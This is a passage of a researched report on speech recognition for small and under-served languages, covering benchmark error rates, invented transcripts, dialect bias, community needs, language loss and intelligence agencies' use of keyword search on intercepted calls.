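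Comparisons within the same languages are more informative. Thirteen languages in Meta's new recordings already had transcribed speech from other sources, so a developer could have listed them as covered. For these languages, a model trained without the new recordings had an average character error rate (CER) of 39.5%, and adding the recordings reduced it to 11.5%. In another experiment, a model trained only on MMS-lab had a CER of 35.7% on FLEURS, although MMS-lab included all the languages tested. A model trained on all the data had a CER of 12.0%.

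The mismatch also matters when a model is trained on spontaneous speech and tested on read speech. *WAXAL* (2026) compares a model trained on its recordings of African speakers describing pictures in their own words with one trained on the read sentences in FLEURS. Each model was tested on both kinds of speech. In Amharic and Shona, the WER was 7 to 10 percentage points higher when the training and test speech differed than when they matched. Good coverage of a language in one kind of speech therefore doesn't ensure accuracy in another.

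### Amharic and Shona, from 2022 to 2026

Early multilingual recognisers officially supported some languages that they could not transcribe at all. OpenAI's Whisper large-v2, for example, supported English, Shona (a major language of Zimbabwe) and Amharic (a major language of Ethiopia). When Meta tested it on the FLEURS benchmark, the word error rate was 4% for English, 121% for Shona and 140% for Amharic.

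In a ten-word sentence, a WER of 140% means fourteen errors, for instance ten wrong words and four extra ones. Whisper therefore did worse than a recogniser that wrote nothing, which would score exactly 100%. Diallo and colleagues give examples of such output from Bambara, which was not in Whisper's training data. For one sentence, the medium-sized Whisper model produced a long row of sixes. Models of two other sizes wrote in Arabic script, although the correct transcript was in Latin letters.

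Speech recognition for Amharic and Shona has improved greatly since then, but not in every model. *FireRedAudio* (2026) introduces an audio model and compares it with two others on FLEURS. *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) tests Omnilingual ASR on FLEURS and WAXAL.

| Recogniser | Speech | Amharic WER | Shona WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | Read | 140% | 121% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Read | 94% | 54% |
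| FireRedAudio | Read | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Read | 18% | 37% |
| Omnilingual ASR, largest | Read | 16% | 15% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Spontaneous | 117% | 111% |
| Omnilingual ASR, largest | Spontaneous | 34% | 25% |

The best error rate for Amharic read aloud is still about four times Whisper's rate in English, but the transcripts are good enough to follow. Whisper's failure in Amharic seems to have come more from its training than from the language. In *BuzzASR*, Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues (2026) tuned a separate copy of Whisper for each of 102 languages, which cut the character error rate in Amharic to less than a sixth of what it had been.

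A low average error rate can hide very high error rates in individual languages. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives an average word error rate of 6.6% on FLEURS, lower than its figures for Google's and OpenAI's models. But *FireRedAudio* reports error rates of between 51% and 94% for the same Qwen model in Amharic, Dholuo, Lao, Luganda and Shona. These five languages alone would add about 3 points to an average over all 102 languages in FLEURS, so the 6.6% almost certainly covers only a selection that excludes many languages like them.

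### What outside tests found

In the broadest outside test, Muchai and colleagues, a Microsoft research team in Nairobi, ran 52 models on 199,438 recordings from six public collections. The 11 models from Meta's Omnilingual and MMS projects had median WERs of 32% to 54%, while the other 41 all had medians of 96% or more. Nineteen of those 41 were built for English only, but the group also included every version of Whisper. For many African languages, Meta's models are therefore far more accurate than the other freely available ones.

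The smallest Omnilingual model had a median WER of 54%, compared with 34% for the largest. *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* (2026) found similar rates for the small model in Pashto, 48% on FLEURS and 45% on Common Voice. Meta's 78% figure is for the largest model, which few phones could run.

Even these results may overstate accuracy, because Meta trained on other parts of several of the collections in the test. Muchai and colleagues advise readers to use the scores to compare models, not to predict how a model will do elsewhere. *AfriVox-v2* (2026), a test of African speech recorded in everyday conditions, raises the same concern. Some models made fewer errors on its unscripted Swahili and Kinyarwanda than on an earlier set of mostly read speech, which suggests that similarity to the training data can matter more than whether the speech is read or unscripted.

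Olufemi and colleagues found higher error rates on spontaneous speech. They tested the largest Omnilingual model on 500 recordings in each of WAXAL's 19 languages, all languages Meta had trained it on. The word error rate averaged 52.3% and ranged from 22% in Malagasy to 85% in Wolaytta, an Ethiopian language. It was above 50% in ten languages. Omnilingual covers more languages than the older and much smaller MMS, but on the 16 WAXAL languages that both support, both averaged 47.8%.

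Omnilingual ASR made more errors on unscripted speech than on read speech in four of the six languages tested on both. In Lingala, the word error rate rose from 12% on read speech to 35% on unscripted speech. In Luganda and Oromo, the system made fewer errors on unscripted speech, though the Oromo comparison used only 41 read sentences.

#### Bambara and Sudanese Arabic

Speech recognition models can make many errors even on speech read aloud in a studio. Diallo and colleagues tested 37 models on an hour of one man reading Mali's constitution in Bambara. The lowest word error rate was 46.8%, from a model made for Bambara, and the largest Omnilingual model had a rate of 62.6%. Legal vocabulary and a strict spelling standard make this a hard test, so everyday sentences might produce fewer errors. But the test was easier in other ways, because the recording had almost no noise and none of the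 French that Bambara speakers often mix in.

Sudanese Arabic has tens of millions of speakers but only about four hours of openly available transcribed speech, all from two television programmes. Hamed (2026), in *What Is in a WER?*, used three hours of it to tune a version of Whisper. On five new speakers from the same programmes, tuning cut the word error rate (WER) from 83% to 43%. On 1.8 hours of other Sudanese broadcasts, the tuned model's WER was 71.5%, not significantly different from the untuned model's 70.1%. Testing only on the original two programmes would have made the tuning look very successful.

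Some of those errors were only differences in spelling. The two collections' transcribers wrote certain letters differently and differed on whether to attach the word for "and" to the next word. When Hamed made the spelling uniform before scoring, the WER on the second collection fell by about 11 to 13 points for models tuned on the first. Two teams could therefore report very different error rates for the same output. Hamed also found that in a widely used copy of the television collection, only 85 of the 3,547 rows paired a recording with the correct transcript.

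#### Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin

Gatere both developed and tested the recognisers for three Kenyan languages, so the results are not independent. The recognisers transcribe speech as it arrives, with a delay of about a second so that they can use the speech that follows as context. The word error rate was 43.0% for Kikuyu, 34.0% for Dholuo and 68.7% for Kalenjin. With spaces ignored, the character error rate was 7.8% for Kikuyu and 8.1% for Dholuo, so some of the word errors were errors in word division.

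Gatere is unusually open about the weaknesses of these figures. Gatere did not train the models on the test recordings, but repeatedly looked at the test results while deciding what to try next, which tends to make the final score look better than it should. The Kalenjin score covers 2,411 recordings and excludes transcripts that contained digits or were very short. Kalenjin's real error rate could well be higher. For comparison, the three general models in *FireRedAudio* had word error rates between 29% and 59% on Dholuo read aloud.

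### Mixed languages, older speakers and noise

Many speakers of minority languages switch to a dominant language in the middle of a sentence, and a recogniser that expects one language may misspell words from the other or output nonsense. Test collections often exclude such speech, as the Bambara one does. Muchai and colleagues plan to test mixed-language speech later, along with noise and changes of subject. Until developers report error rates for mixed-language speech separately, a speaker in Bamako cannot judge from a low Bambara error rate how well a recogniser will handle sentences that switch into French.

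Age matters most for endangered languages, whose most fluent speakers are often old. Most Ikema speakers are over 60, but the character error rate (CER) of 14.8% that Taguchi and colleagues report mostly measures how well their recogniser transcribes the one man who recorded much of their material. A version that writes Japanese characters had a CER of 21% in the same test, but on a new five-minute recording its output differed from the two transcribers' versions by 25% and 30%. The difference fell to 20% when the researchers ignored minor spelling variations. Few developers report results by age, although Te Hiku Media's test with Māori elders born before 1930 shows this is possible.

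Noise is better studied, and the results are fairly encouraging. Keren and colleagues used software to estimate the background noise in each test recording. Errors were most common in the noisiest 1%. In the next noisiest 4%, the Transformer version had an average CER of 10% or less, whether a language had much or little training speech, and the rate hardly changed in cleaner recordings. But the quality checks on Meta's paid recordings had treated street noise, strong wind, a crowing rooster or a second voice as serious faults, and the team fixed or excluded recordings that failed. The results show that Omnilingual ASR tolerates moderate noise, but not that it can cope with a market or a family all talking at once.

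### Invented text

Speech recognisers sometimes produce fluent sentences that nobody said. Transformer decoders are especially prone to this because they rely partly on their own earlier output. When the audio contains little usable information, they may continue with something common in their training data or repeat themselves indefinitely. In Hamed's tests, Whisper wrote "yes, yes, yes" over and over, or the Arabic for "subscribe to the channel", a phrase it had presumably learned from online videos.

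Loops and stock phrases made up about 1.4% of Whisper large-v3's transcripts on the second Sudanese collection but caused 14% of its word errors. Collapsing the repetitions would have reduced the WER from 66% to 58%, according to a rough check that Hamed devised after seeing the output. Two recognisers with the same WER may therefore fail very differently, one by misspelling words throughout and the other by transcribing most recordings tolerably and inventing the rest. Invented sentences are more dangerous for anyone who relies on the transcript because their fluency makes them harder to recognise as errors than misspelt words.

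Silence is a good test of whether a speech recogniser invents words, because any words it outputs must be wrong. Diallo and colleagues kept eight stretches of silence or music in their Bambara recordings for this purpose. Word error rate can't be calculated for these stretches alone, because the formula divides by the number of words in the correct transcript, which is zero. Developers would do better to report how often a model outputs words when nobody is speaking.

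### What an honest claim would state

Developers who claim to cover a language should report what kind of speech they tested, who was speaking, how many words the recogniser got wrong and what it is good enough for. Hamed's checklist for small languages adds some easy precautions: keeping the test speakers out of the training data, testing on a second source, publishing the spelling rules and counting invented passages separately. *AfriVox-v2* also gives separate error rates for recordings that contain names or numbers, which matter a great deal in a clinic or a bank.

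The acceptable error rate depends on the intended use. Diallo and colleagues say that transcription services typically need a WER below 10% and voice assistants one below 15%. By the voice assistant standard, Omnilingual ASR would cover none of WAXAL's 19 languages for spontaneous speech. A linguist can work with a much higher error rate. When Taguchi and colleagues gave two people drafts from the Ikema recogniser to correct, they worked 19% and 23% faster than without a draft. The test involved only two people and a few minutes of speech, so it is weak evidence of the size of the benefit, but it suggests that a poor transcript can still save an expert some typing.

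Meta could not easily run detailed tests in 1,600 languages, but it could publish a list of the languages it has tested only on scripture and let users add results from their own recordings. The Shona entry might show that the largest model gets about 15% of words wrong when people read sentences aloud and 25% when they describe pictures, based on 300 and 500 recordings respectively. It would also include a note that there are no separate results for phone calls, older speakers or speech mixed with English, and that the output is suitable for drafts that a Shona speaker will correct.

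## What speakers lose when machines do not understand them

People can do without a speech recogniser in their language until something they need depends on one. When a clinic or tax office replaces its receptionist with an automated phone line that asks callers to say what they want, callers whose language the software can't transcribe have to switch to another language, ask somebody else to call, or go without the service.

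### How a missing recogniser becomes a missed service

Automated phone lines that do not understand a language harm some of its speakers more than others. A bilingual office worker in Nairobi can easily switch from Dholuo to English. Her grandmother may speak no English, so she asks a grandson to phone the clinic and has to tell him what is wrong with her. If she would rather keep the illness private, she may not go to the clinic at all. Nobody seems to have counted how often callers do each of these things, so it is hard to say how much harm the lines cause.

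Even when a recogniser exists, the services people use may not include it. *Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for African Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a review of research, says that Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant recognise no African languages. Yet *Opportunities and Challenges of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems for Low-Resource Language Speakers* (Reitmaier, Wallington and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google already offered software developers a transcription service for isiZulu by 2022. The service also covered Afrikaans but not isiXhosa, which is more widely spoken in South Africa than Afrikaans.

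A recogniser may also be too inaccurate to help. *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* reports a word error rate of 79% for one recogniser tested on Yoruba. In *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) warn against assuming that a system serves people just because their speech is in its training data.

The clinic could also help the grandmother by keeping a receptionist who speaks Dholuo. For a language with a few thousand speakers, relying on a receptionist who speaks it may be cheaper and safer than building a speech recogniser, and it would work the same day. Technology companies rarely mention this option, perhaps because it doesn't involve them.

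### Clinics, captions and archives

People have suggested many uses for speech recognisers in small languages but have documented few cases of what speakers lose without them. In health care, Keren and colleagues report that practitioners in Nigerian community clinics use Meta's Omnilingual ASR to transcribe Hausa, "with the intention of improving documentation and patient care", but they give no results. To judge the project, we would need to know whether the notes became more complete and how often staff had to correct a drug name or a dose. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers, so even a success would show little about clinics that serve a small language.

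Reitmaier and colleagues recorded a smaller loss in Mumbai. During the COVID-19 vaccination drive, a Marathi speaker had to search hard for the number of the hospital gate she needed because it was in a voice message. She could have found it at a glance in a text message.

Evidence on public services is even weaker. In *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English*, Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues (2025) expect better speech recognition to help people who call banks and government offices, but they don't document cases of callers failing to get through.

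Some readers can work around errors in transcripts and captions more easily than others. A cousin who reads a garbled transcript of a voicemail can often guess the right word because she knows the speaker. A stranger watching a video may not be able to, even after listening to the audio. Deaf members of the speaker's own community can't check the audio, so they probably lose the most from bad captions.

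A one-letter transcription error can hide a recording in an archive. Kukatj and Kukatja are unrelated Aboriginal languages from places thousands of kilometres apart. If a recogniser drops the last letter of *Kukatja*, a search for the name will miss the recording. Interviews in several languages are harder to index. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) uses a 1,198-word test passage that moves between English, Māori and Chinese languages including Cantonese and Taishanese. If software transcribed only the English, a historian could search only part of what the speakers said.

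### Black and white speakers in the United States

The best-known study of unequal speech recognition is about English speakers. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They selected 2,141 short clips from each group, 19.8 hours in total, matched by clip length and the speaker's age and gender.

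The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. All five systems showed a large gap. Microsoft's, the most accurate, had rates of 27% and 15%, and Apple's, the least accurate, had 45% and 23%. The error rate was highest for Black men, at 41%. Transcripts had more than half their words wrong, perhaps enough to make them useless, for 23% of the clips of Black speakers and 1.6% of the clips of white speakers.

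Koenecke and colleagues also counted features of African American Vernacular English, such as leaving out *is* in "he a pastor", in 50 clips from each of the three places where they had recordings of Black speakers.

| Place | Speakers | Dialect features per 100 words | Median word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | 21 Black | 19 | 38% |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 9 | 31% |
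| Rochester, New York | 13 Black | 5 | 20% |
| Sacramento, California | 17 white | not counted | 18% |
| Humboldt County, California | 25 white | not counted | 15% |

Errors rose with the number of dialect features, and the error rate in Rochester was close to that in Sacramento. The systems therefore seem to have had trouble with a way of speaking that some Black Americans use much more than others.

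The next question was whether the difficulty lay in the words or in their pronunciation. A recogniser of that period typically combined an acoustic model, which dealt with sounds, and a language model, which predicted the next word. The companies kept their language models private, so the researchers used public ones and measured perplexity, roughly the number of words that could reasonably come next:

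perplexity = exp[ −(1/(*N* − 1)) Σ log P(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁) ]

Here *N* is the number of words, the sum runs from the second word to the last, and P is the probability that the model assigns to each word given the earlier ones. Lower values mean more predictable speech. With GPT-2, perplexity averaged 45 for the Black speakers' clips and 55 for the white speakers', so the Black speakers' words should have been slightly easier to transcribe. The gap in errors was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. Both results suggest that the gap came from the acoustic models, which were probably trained on too little speech from people like those in Princeville.

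The error rates are now out of date, and some of the gap may be regional, because all the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers lived in the east. But gaps between dialects have not disappeared. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) reports worse recognition of West Yorkshire English than of another British variety, and traces most errors on Newcastle English to pronunciation. If English speakers in a rich country still have this problem, a single error rate for Kichwa or Fula is unlikely to hold for all dialects of either language.

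### Changing how one speaks

People often respond to errors by changing their speech. One of the Marathi speakers in Mumbai re-recorded a message and found that the software worked perfectly if he spoke slowly "with the right enunciation". *Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias*, a personal essay in Scientific American, describes how its writer had to adapt to such software and finally gave up Siri.

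Slowing down for a machine is a small burden, since people already do it for foreigners and deaf relatives. Hutchinson and colleagues are more concerned about how speakers explain the failure. They cite research in which members of minority groups felt that the computer "doesn't like" how they spoke, or that its makers had not designed it for people like them. Speakers of a standard variety tend to blame the software, whereas others may blame themselves and become more self-conscious. The harm is real, but it is probably small when the software mishears a song title and larger when the speaker's teachers also told them that they spoke badly.

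Adaptation can also hide the problem from developers. If speakers switch to standard English whenever they use a voice assistant, the company's records will contain standard English and few errors. Speakers who have given up on the assistant will not appear in the records. The company may conclude that nobody wants support for the variety these speakers use elsewhere.

### The risks of building for Aboriginal English

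About 80% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people speak Aboriginal English, which combines features of English and ancestral languages and has no standard spelling. Google and the University of Western Australia are working together to improve speech recognition for it, and the paper by Hutchinson and colleagues describes what could go wrong with both the finished software and the project itself.

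Speech software might not suit speakers of Aboriginal English even if it transcribes them accurately. Some may prefer standard English for commands, because it is quicker, and Aboriginal English for messages to their families. Hutchinson and colleagues say there is too little research to know. They also describe "gratuitous concurrence", in which Indigenous people answer *yes* to a non-Indigenous questioner without fully understanding the question. If callers do the same with an automated line, it could transcribe the *yes* correctly and still send them to the wrong service.

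Training recordings may also fail to represent how people speak. Aboriginal English ranges from "light" varieties close to Australian English to "heavy" ones that most speakers of standard English can't understand. People who feel uneasy while recording may switch to the standard variety, and the software then learns from speech they don't use at home.

Besides self-blame, Hutchinson and colleagues fear the "torquing" of identity. The sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star used this term for the pain of people forced into categories that don't fit, as under apartheid's racial classification. A recogniser might replace *unna*, a tag that speakers add to a sentence, with a similar-sounding dictionary word, or write *Black* for a person who deliberately spells it *Blak*. The comparison with apartheid seems too strong for a bad caption, which the speaker can correct or ignore. It is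 more apt when an official relies on software to decide what someone speaks, as can happen in asylum procedures.

The project itself risks damaging the community's trust, leaving the community out of decisions, ignoring its rights over data and failing to credit Indigenous experts. Questions to speakers could also bring up trauma or secret knowledge. An earlier project by two of the researchers used "yarning", an Indigenous form of conversation and storytelling, and recorded stories of dispossession and suicide, which remain closed to outsiders. For the Google project, an Indigenous-owned company designed prompts on general topics instead. People record at home, and an Indigenous team removes sensitive material before sharing the recordings. Using general prompts is the right decision, although the answers will probably resemble everyday talk less than yarning does.

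These precautions are thorough, but Google, Hutchinson's employer, funded the project and set its goal, so the community did not decide whether a recogniser should come first. The paper gives no error rates or user trials, and its evidence for psychological harm comes from other groups. Its list of things to watch for is well argued, and the project could now measure how many of them occur.

### What people in Langa and Mumbai wanted

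Reitmaier and colleagues asked speakers what they would do with a speech recogniser and then gave them one to try. They began with a workshop in Langa, a township in Cape Town where most people speak isiXhosa. Twelve residents of Langa and a nearby township took part. The researchers had planned to discuss spoken reminders and searches for music and videos.

Eleven of the twelve participants preferred to record reminders in English. One young man said that a reminder in isiXhosa would mean "I'm still living in the past". A woman used isiXhosa for family events such as funerals because it let her show respect, but found English easier for notes of community meetings. When the researchers asked participants to practise spoken reminders, most pairs soon began having ordinary conversations by voice message instead.

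All twelve participants at the first workshop sent voice messages every day. The twelve participants at a second workshop said they mostly used isiXhosa for these messages. They had trouble finding old messages, and agreed that anything more than about three months old wasn't worth the search. They liked the idea of transcripts, which would let them read a message privately on a bus or look up a word they hadn't caught.

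The recogniser that the team built for them was poor, with a word error rate of 87.5% on less than five minutes of real messages. It had been trained on 50 hours of people reading aloud. It sometimes output English words when nobody had spoken English. Participants still wanted it to handle both languages, because they mix them, and encouraged the researchers to improve it.

In Dharavi, a crowded neighbourhood of Mumbai, ten Marathi speakers tried a better speech recogniser for a week. A primary school coordinator, overwhelmed by voice messages from children, was one of two who asked to keep it after the trial. Another participant used it to check a message from his supervisor during a meeting.

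These groups were small and already used WhatsApp, so they can't represent all speakers of isiXhosa or Marathi. They may also have been polite to researchers who paid them, although Reitmaier and colleagues note that people in Langa had freely criticised an earlier prototype. Their answers are still informative. Participants in Langa were happy to use English for their own reminders, but they spoke isiXhosa to their families and wanted software that helped with those conversations. Asking only whether they wanted "speech recognition in isiXhosa" would have missed this difference.

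### Whether missing technology kills languages

Keren and colleagues claim more broadly that a lack of technology "accelerates language shift" towards dominant languages. They cite Kornai's *Digital Language Death* (2013), which estimated that over 95% of languages had already lost the capacity to enter digital life.

Kornai collected data on 8,426 languages, living and dead, in 2012 and 2013, including numbers of speakers, the size of each Wikipedia, the text found on websites, and whether a spellchecker existed. Statistical models then learned from clear examples of digitally living and dead languages and classified the rest. With two classes, a model of this type gives each language a probability of being digitally alive:

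*p* = 1 / (1 + exp[−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *wₙxₙ*)])

Each *x* is a fact about the language, such as the logarithm of its number of speakers. Each *w* is a weight for how strongly that fact is associated with digital life, and *b* is a constant. When Kornai combined the results of the ten best models, about 170 languages were classed as digitally alive or becoming so, 140 as borderline and more than 96% as digitally dead.

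The result partly follows from how Kornai chose the examples. All the examples of languages with no digital presence came from a group of 6,541 that lacked a Wikipedia, a spellchecker and several other written resources, so the models learned to classify languages without those resources as digitally dead. Using different examples produced almost the same result, but they came from the same group. Kornai also left out mobile phone use, because there was not enough data, and did not survey speech recognition. A search of websites would have missed the voice messages that people in Langa send every day.

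According to Artdaily's *Conference explores the digital survival of Indigenous languages* (2026), Manuel Mager Hois of Mexico's Universidad Iberoamericana takes a broader view of digital survival that includes whether people can teach, translate and create new knowledge in the language.

Kornai's count would not show that missing technology makes people abandon a language, even if the count were right. The formula's weights measure association, and the strongest predictor of digital life was how healthy the language already was offline. Companies build tools for languages that people write and schools teach, so a language's decline could cause its lack of tools, and poverty or a small population could cause both.

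Two of Kornai's own examples suggest that the link between technology and language use is loose. Nynorsk, one of Norway's two official written standards, had state support, prosperous users and one of the fifty largest Wikipedias. Yet Kornai found only 26 million words of it on Norwegian websites, compared with 1,620 million in Bokmål, the other standard. Mandinka, spoken by 1.35 million people in West Africa, had almost no written presence online, but speakers of all ages still thought well of it. If missing technology drives people away from a language, Mandinka should have weakened since 2013, which researchers could check.

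Families and schools have a much clearer influence on whether a language survives. Parents who stop speaking a language to their children usually do so before the children own a phone. In Australia, governments took Aboriginal children from their families and pressed pupils to speak English. Most of the country's more than 400 ancestral languages are now extinct or critically endangered, and speech recognition could not have prevented that. Worldwide, languages are more endangered where average schooling is longer and where there are more roads. These are correlations, but lessons in a dominant language, or a move to the city, would plausibly change what people speak.

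Once a child is bilingual, technology may add to the pressure to use the dominant language. The young man in Langa associated isiXhosa with the past, and a phone that works only in English is unlikely to weaken that association. But he might have chosen English even if the phone had understood both languages. The claim that missing technology speeds language loss is therefore plausible but unproven, and it should not be the main reason for building a speech recogniser.

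### Whether a community needs a recogniser

Meta's argument depends only partly on language loss. Keren and colleagues also write that not building recognisers for small languages "is itself a decision". That is true, but it doesn't make the decision wrong. The community may be better off if a company spends the same money on bilingual teachers instead.

*Assessing Digital Language Support on a Global Scale* (2022) cites the linguist Steven Bird's view that multilingual people don't necessarily want full digital support for each language. They may already use a dominant language with machines and have other hopes for their own. Hutchinson and colleagues also cite work by Bird and Dean Yibarbuk on what learners of oral languages might need from technology that doesn't depend on writing.

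The reminders in Langa fit Bird's view, but the voice messages show that people may want a recogniser for conversations with each other. Liu and colleagues surveyed 23 teachers of endangered languages from four communities, and most also thought speech recognition could be useful, along with writing, video processing and learning apps. The survey was informal, and the teachers did not have to choose between these tools. Liu and colleagues suggest that chatbots and hands-free phones may not be a priority for a community trying to train new speakers, and that classroom tools would help sooner.

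People may also reject a tool that works. Prud'hommeaux, Jimerson and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Supporting Endangered Language Documentation*, found that language learners transcribed recordings faster and more accurately when they corrected a recogniser's draft. Yet most community members in the study preferred to work without a draft. Typing out an elder's words from scratch may be good practice for learners, and correcting a draft would then give them less of it.

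Bird's argument is strong for bilingual people who are content with their current arrangements, but much weaker for someone who speaks no dominant language and needs a service that no longer has staff to answer the phone. These speakers may be few and mostly elderly, so a survey of what the majority wants could easily miss them. They have the best claim to help, whether through speech recognition or a person answering the phone.

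To find out what a community needs, researchers could start by counting the people who can't use the dominant language and listing the services they have trouble reaching. They could then lend bilingual speakers phones that recognise both languages about equally well and record, with permission, which language they choose for messages, searches and reminders. Otherwise, speakers might choose English only because it works better, as some may do with today's phones. The community could also decide how to divide a fixed budget among a speech recogniser, teachers and work on its archive, which would reveal more than asking whether each is useful.

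Testing the effect on language loss would take years. Researchers could compare similar communities that receive a recogniser at different times and measure how much of the talk between parents and children is in the minority language:

effect = (change with a recogniser) − (change without one)

If the share fell from 60% to 55% in communities with a recogniser and from 60% to 50% in those without one, the estimated effect of the recogniser would be to reduce the fall by 5 percentage points. This estimate assumes that the share would otherwise have changed at the same rate in both groups, so it could be wrong if, for example, a new bilingual school opened in one of them.

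## Searching and transcribing intercepted speech in small languages

A million three-minute phone calls contain 50,000 hours of speech, about as much as 25 people working full time could listen to in a year. An intelligence agency can hire 25 people who know English or Russian, but for a language with 20,000 speakers, it would have to find 25 people it trusts who are willing to spy on their own community. It is more likely to tap a few phones and ignore the rest.

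Speech recognition makes mass listening practical even when few people know the language. Software transcribes every call and searches the text in seconds, so those few people listen only to the calls that the search picks out. When Meta launched Omnilingual ASR, it promoted the system as a way to turn speech into text that people can search and analyse. Historians working with old interviews and intelligence agencies working with phone calls both want this capability.

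### A search system in one week

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, funded work on this problem through its Babel programme. The programme developed keyword search, which finds where given words are spoken in a body of recordings. *Babel* (Harper, 2011), a briefing for possible contractors, described analysts who obtain a large volume of speech in a language that few of them understand. Building a recogniser took months or years at the time, and the programme aimed to do it in a week for "any spoken human language".

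According to Gales, Knill and Ragni's *Low-Resource Speech Recognition and Keyword-Spotting*, the programme ran from March 2012 to November 2016. In each of its four periods, competing teams developed their methods on practice languages, starting with Cantonese, Pashto, Tagalog and Turkish. IARPA then gave them a surprise language and a deadline, which was four weeks in the first period and one week in the last, when the language was Georgian. IARPA preferred languages that nobody on the teams spoke, so that the methods could not depend on a local expert.

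Rubino, in *IARPA's Contribution to Human Language Technology Development for Low Resource Languages*, concludes that the teams proved a week was enough. But the week did not include collecting and transcribing the recordings, which IARPA supplied. For each language, the teams received 40 to 80 hours of transcribed speech, though some tests limited them to ten hours or three. Rubino counts 26 languages, while Gales and colleagues count 25.

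Most of these languages have millions of speakers. IARPA chose them partly by number of native speakers, quality of phone connections and whether the region was stable enough for safe recording, criteria that disadvantage small and persecuted communities. The list still included Dholuo, Guarani and Kurmanji, the main Kurdish variety in Turkey.

Harper's *Babel Program* describes how a contractor planned to collect the speech. About 2,000 people per language would sign consent forms, then talk on the phone to an automated system and to a friend of their choice. Some called from cars, streets or restaurants, and in one Cantonese recording a mother tells her child to wait until she has finished her call. The government received no names, and a civil liberties office found no problems with the plan. These protections were good, but they covered only the people who took part.

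### Why a poor transcript is good enough for a search

Babel's recognisers typically had word error rates of 30% to 70%. Keyword search can still work at these rates because the recogniser saves a lattice as well as its best guess. The lattice is a network of other words that might fit the sound, with a probability for each. If someone says "bridge" and the best guess is "fridge", the lattice may still contain "bridge", and a search for it will find the call. An analyst then listens to the call to check the match.

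IARPA scored these searches with a measure called term-weighted value:

value = 1 − (P_miss + 999.9 × P_false alarm)

P_miss is the share of a keyword's occurrences that the system fails to find. P_false alarm is the number of false alarms divided by the number of chances to raise one, counted as roughly one per second of speech. The official score averages the result over all keywords. A perfect system scores 1, and one that finds nothing scores 0.

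Suppose people say a word 20 times in ten hours of speech. A system that finds it ten times and raises seven false alarms has a P_miss of 0.5 and a P_false alarm of 7/35,980, so its value is about 0.31. IARPA's minimum was 0.3. A system could therefore pass even if it missed half the occurrences and about two in five of its results were wrong.

In the final period, IARPA also wanted a word error rate of 50% or less. A 50% error rate is far too high for a transcription service or voice assistant, so a recogniser may be good enough to search people's phone calls long before it is good enough to take their dictation. In Georgian, a Cambridge system got about half the words wrong and still scored 0.60 on search, with the threshold chosen afterwards to maximise the score.

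Public text also makes recorded speech easier to search. Gales and colleagues had 535,000 words of Pashto transcripts and added 105 million words from the web. The word error rate fell only from 44.1% to 43.8%, but the search score for keywords missing from the transcripts rose from 0.24 to 0.41. Pashto speakers who published news and blog posts had unknowingly helped make phone calls in their language easier to search.

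### Searching in English

Babel still required somebody who could choose keywords in the language and understand the results. IARPA's next programme, MATERIAL, launched in 2017, aimed to remove that requirement. Its systems had to take a query in English, search speech and text in another language, and return short English summaries of what they found. The first three languages were Swahili, Tagalog and Somali, followed by Lithuanian and Bulgarian. Systems also had to sort documents by subject, including politics, military matters, religion, sport and lifestyle.

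To test the summaries, IARPA had English speakers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judge whether each document was relevant. Good summaries helped them reject false alarms, but poor ones led them to reject relevant documents. This is a sensible test of a system for people who don't know the language, but the first person to judge a call using such a system may be unable to tell when the software has misheard it.

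### Intelligence recordings in civilian research

IARPA released the Babel recordings to other researchers, partly through the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. The recordings are useful because they capture friends talking over poor phone lines, while most collections for small languages contain people reading aloud. Meta used Babel speech in pre-training for MMS. For Omnilingual ASR, Keren and colleagues licensed 17 of the Babel language packs and trained the recogniser on the transcripts in them.

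A Dholuo speaker who uses Omnilingual ASR may therefore benefit from recordings that an intelligence agency commissioned. This is not sinister in itself, and leaving the recordings unused would be wasteful. But it shows how hard it is to separate civilian research from intelligence research, because training a recogniser on telephone conversations makes it better at transcribing both calls that speakers want transcribed and calls that have been intercepted.

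### Unit 8200 and Palestinian Arabic

The most detailed public account of such software in use concerns Palestinian Arabic. The language is not endangered, since millions of people speak it and children learn it at home. But it is an under-served spoken variety, because Arabic speakers mostly use standard Arabic for formal writing and so most language technology has been built for that form.

In March 2025 +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian published a joint investigation into Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit. The Guardian's *Israeli military reservists using expertise gained at Google, Meta and Microsoft* (2025) reports that the unit had trained a large language model on intercepted phone conversations and text messages. The training material was mainly Palestinian Arabic but included Lebanese dialects, according to The Jerusalem Post. The model was meant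 to work like ChatGPT, answering officers' questions about the people under surveillance.

+972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* explains why the unit built its own language model. OpenAI had refused the unit direct access to its model, and existing models handled standard Arabic but not the dialects. Few transcripts of everyday spoken Arabic were available online, but the unit had intercepted conversations to train on. One source said that even a call telling a friend to come outside because somebody was waiting by the school was "gold" for training. Another said the training data totaled 100 billion words of Arabic, only some of it from surveillance.

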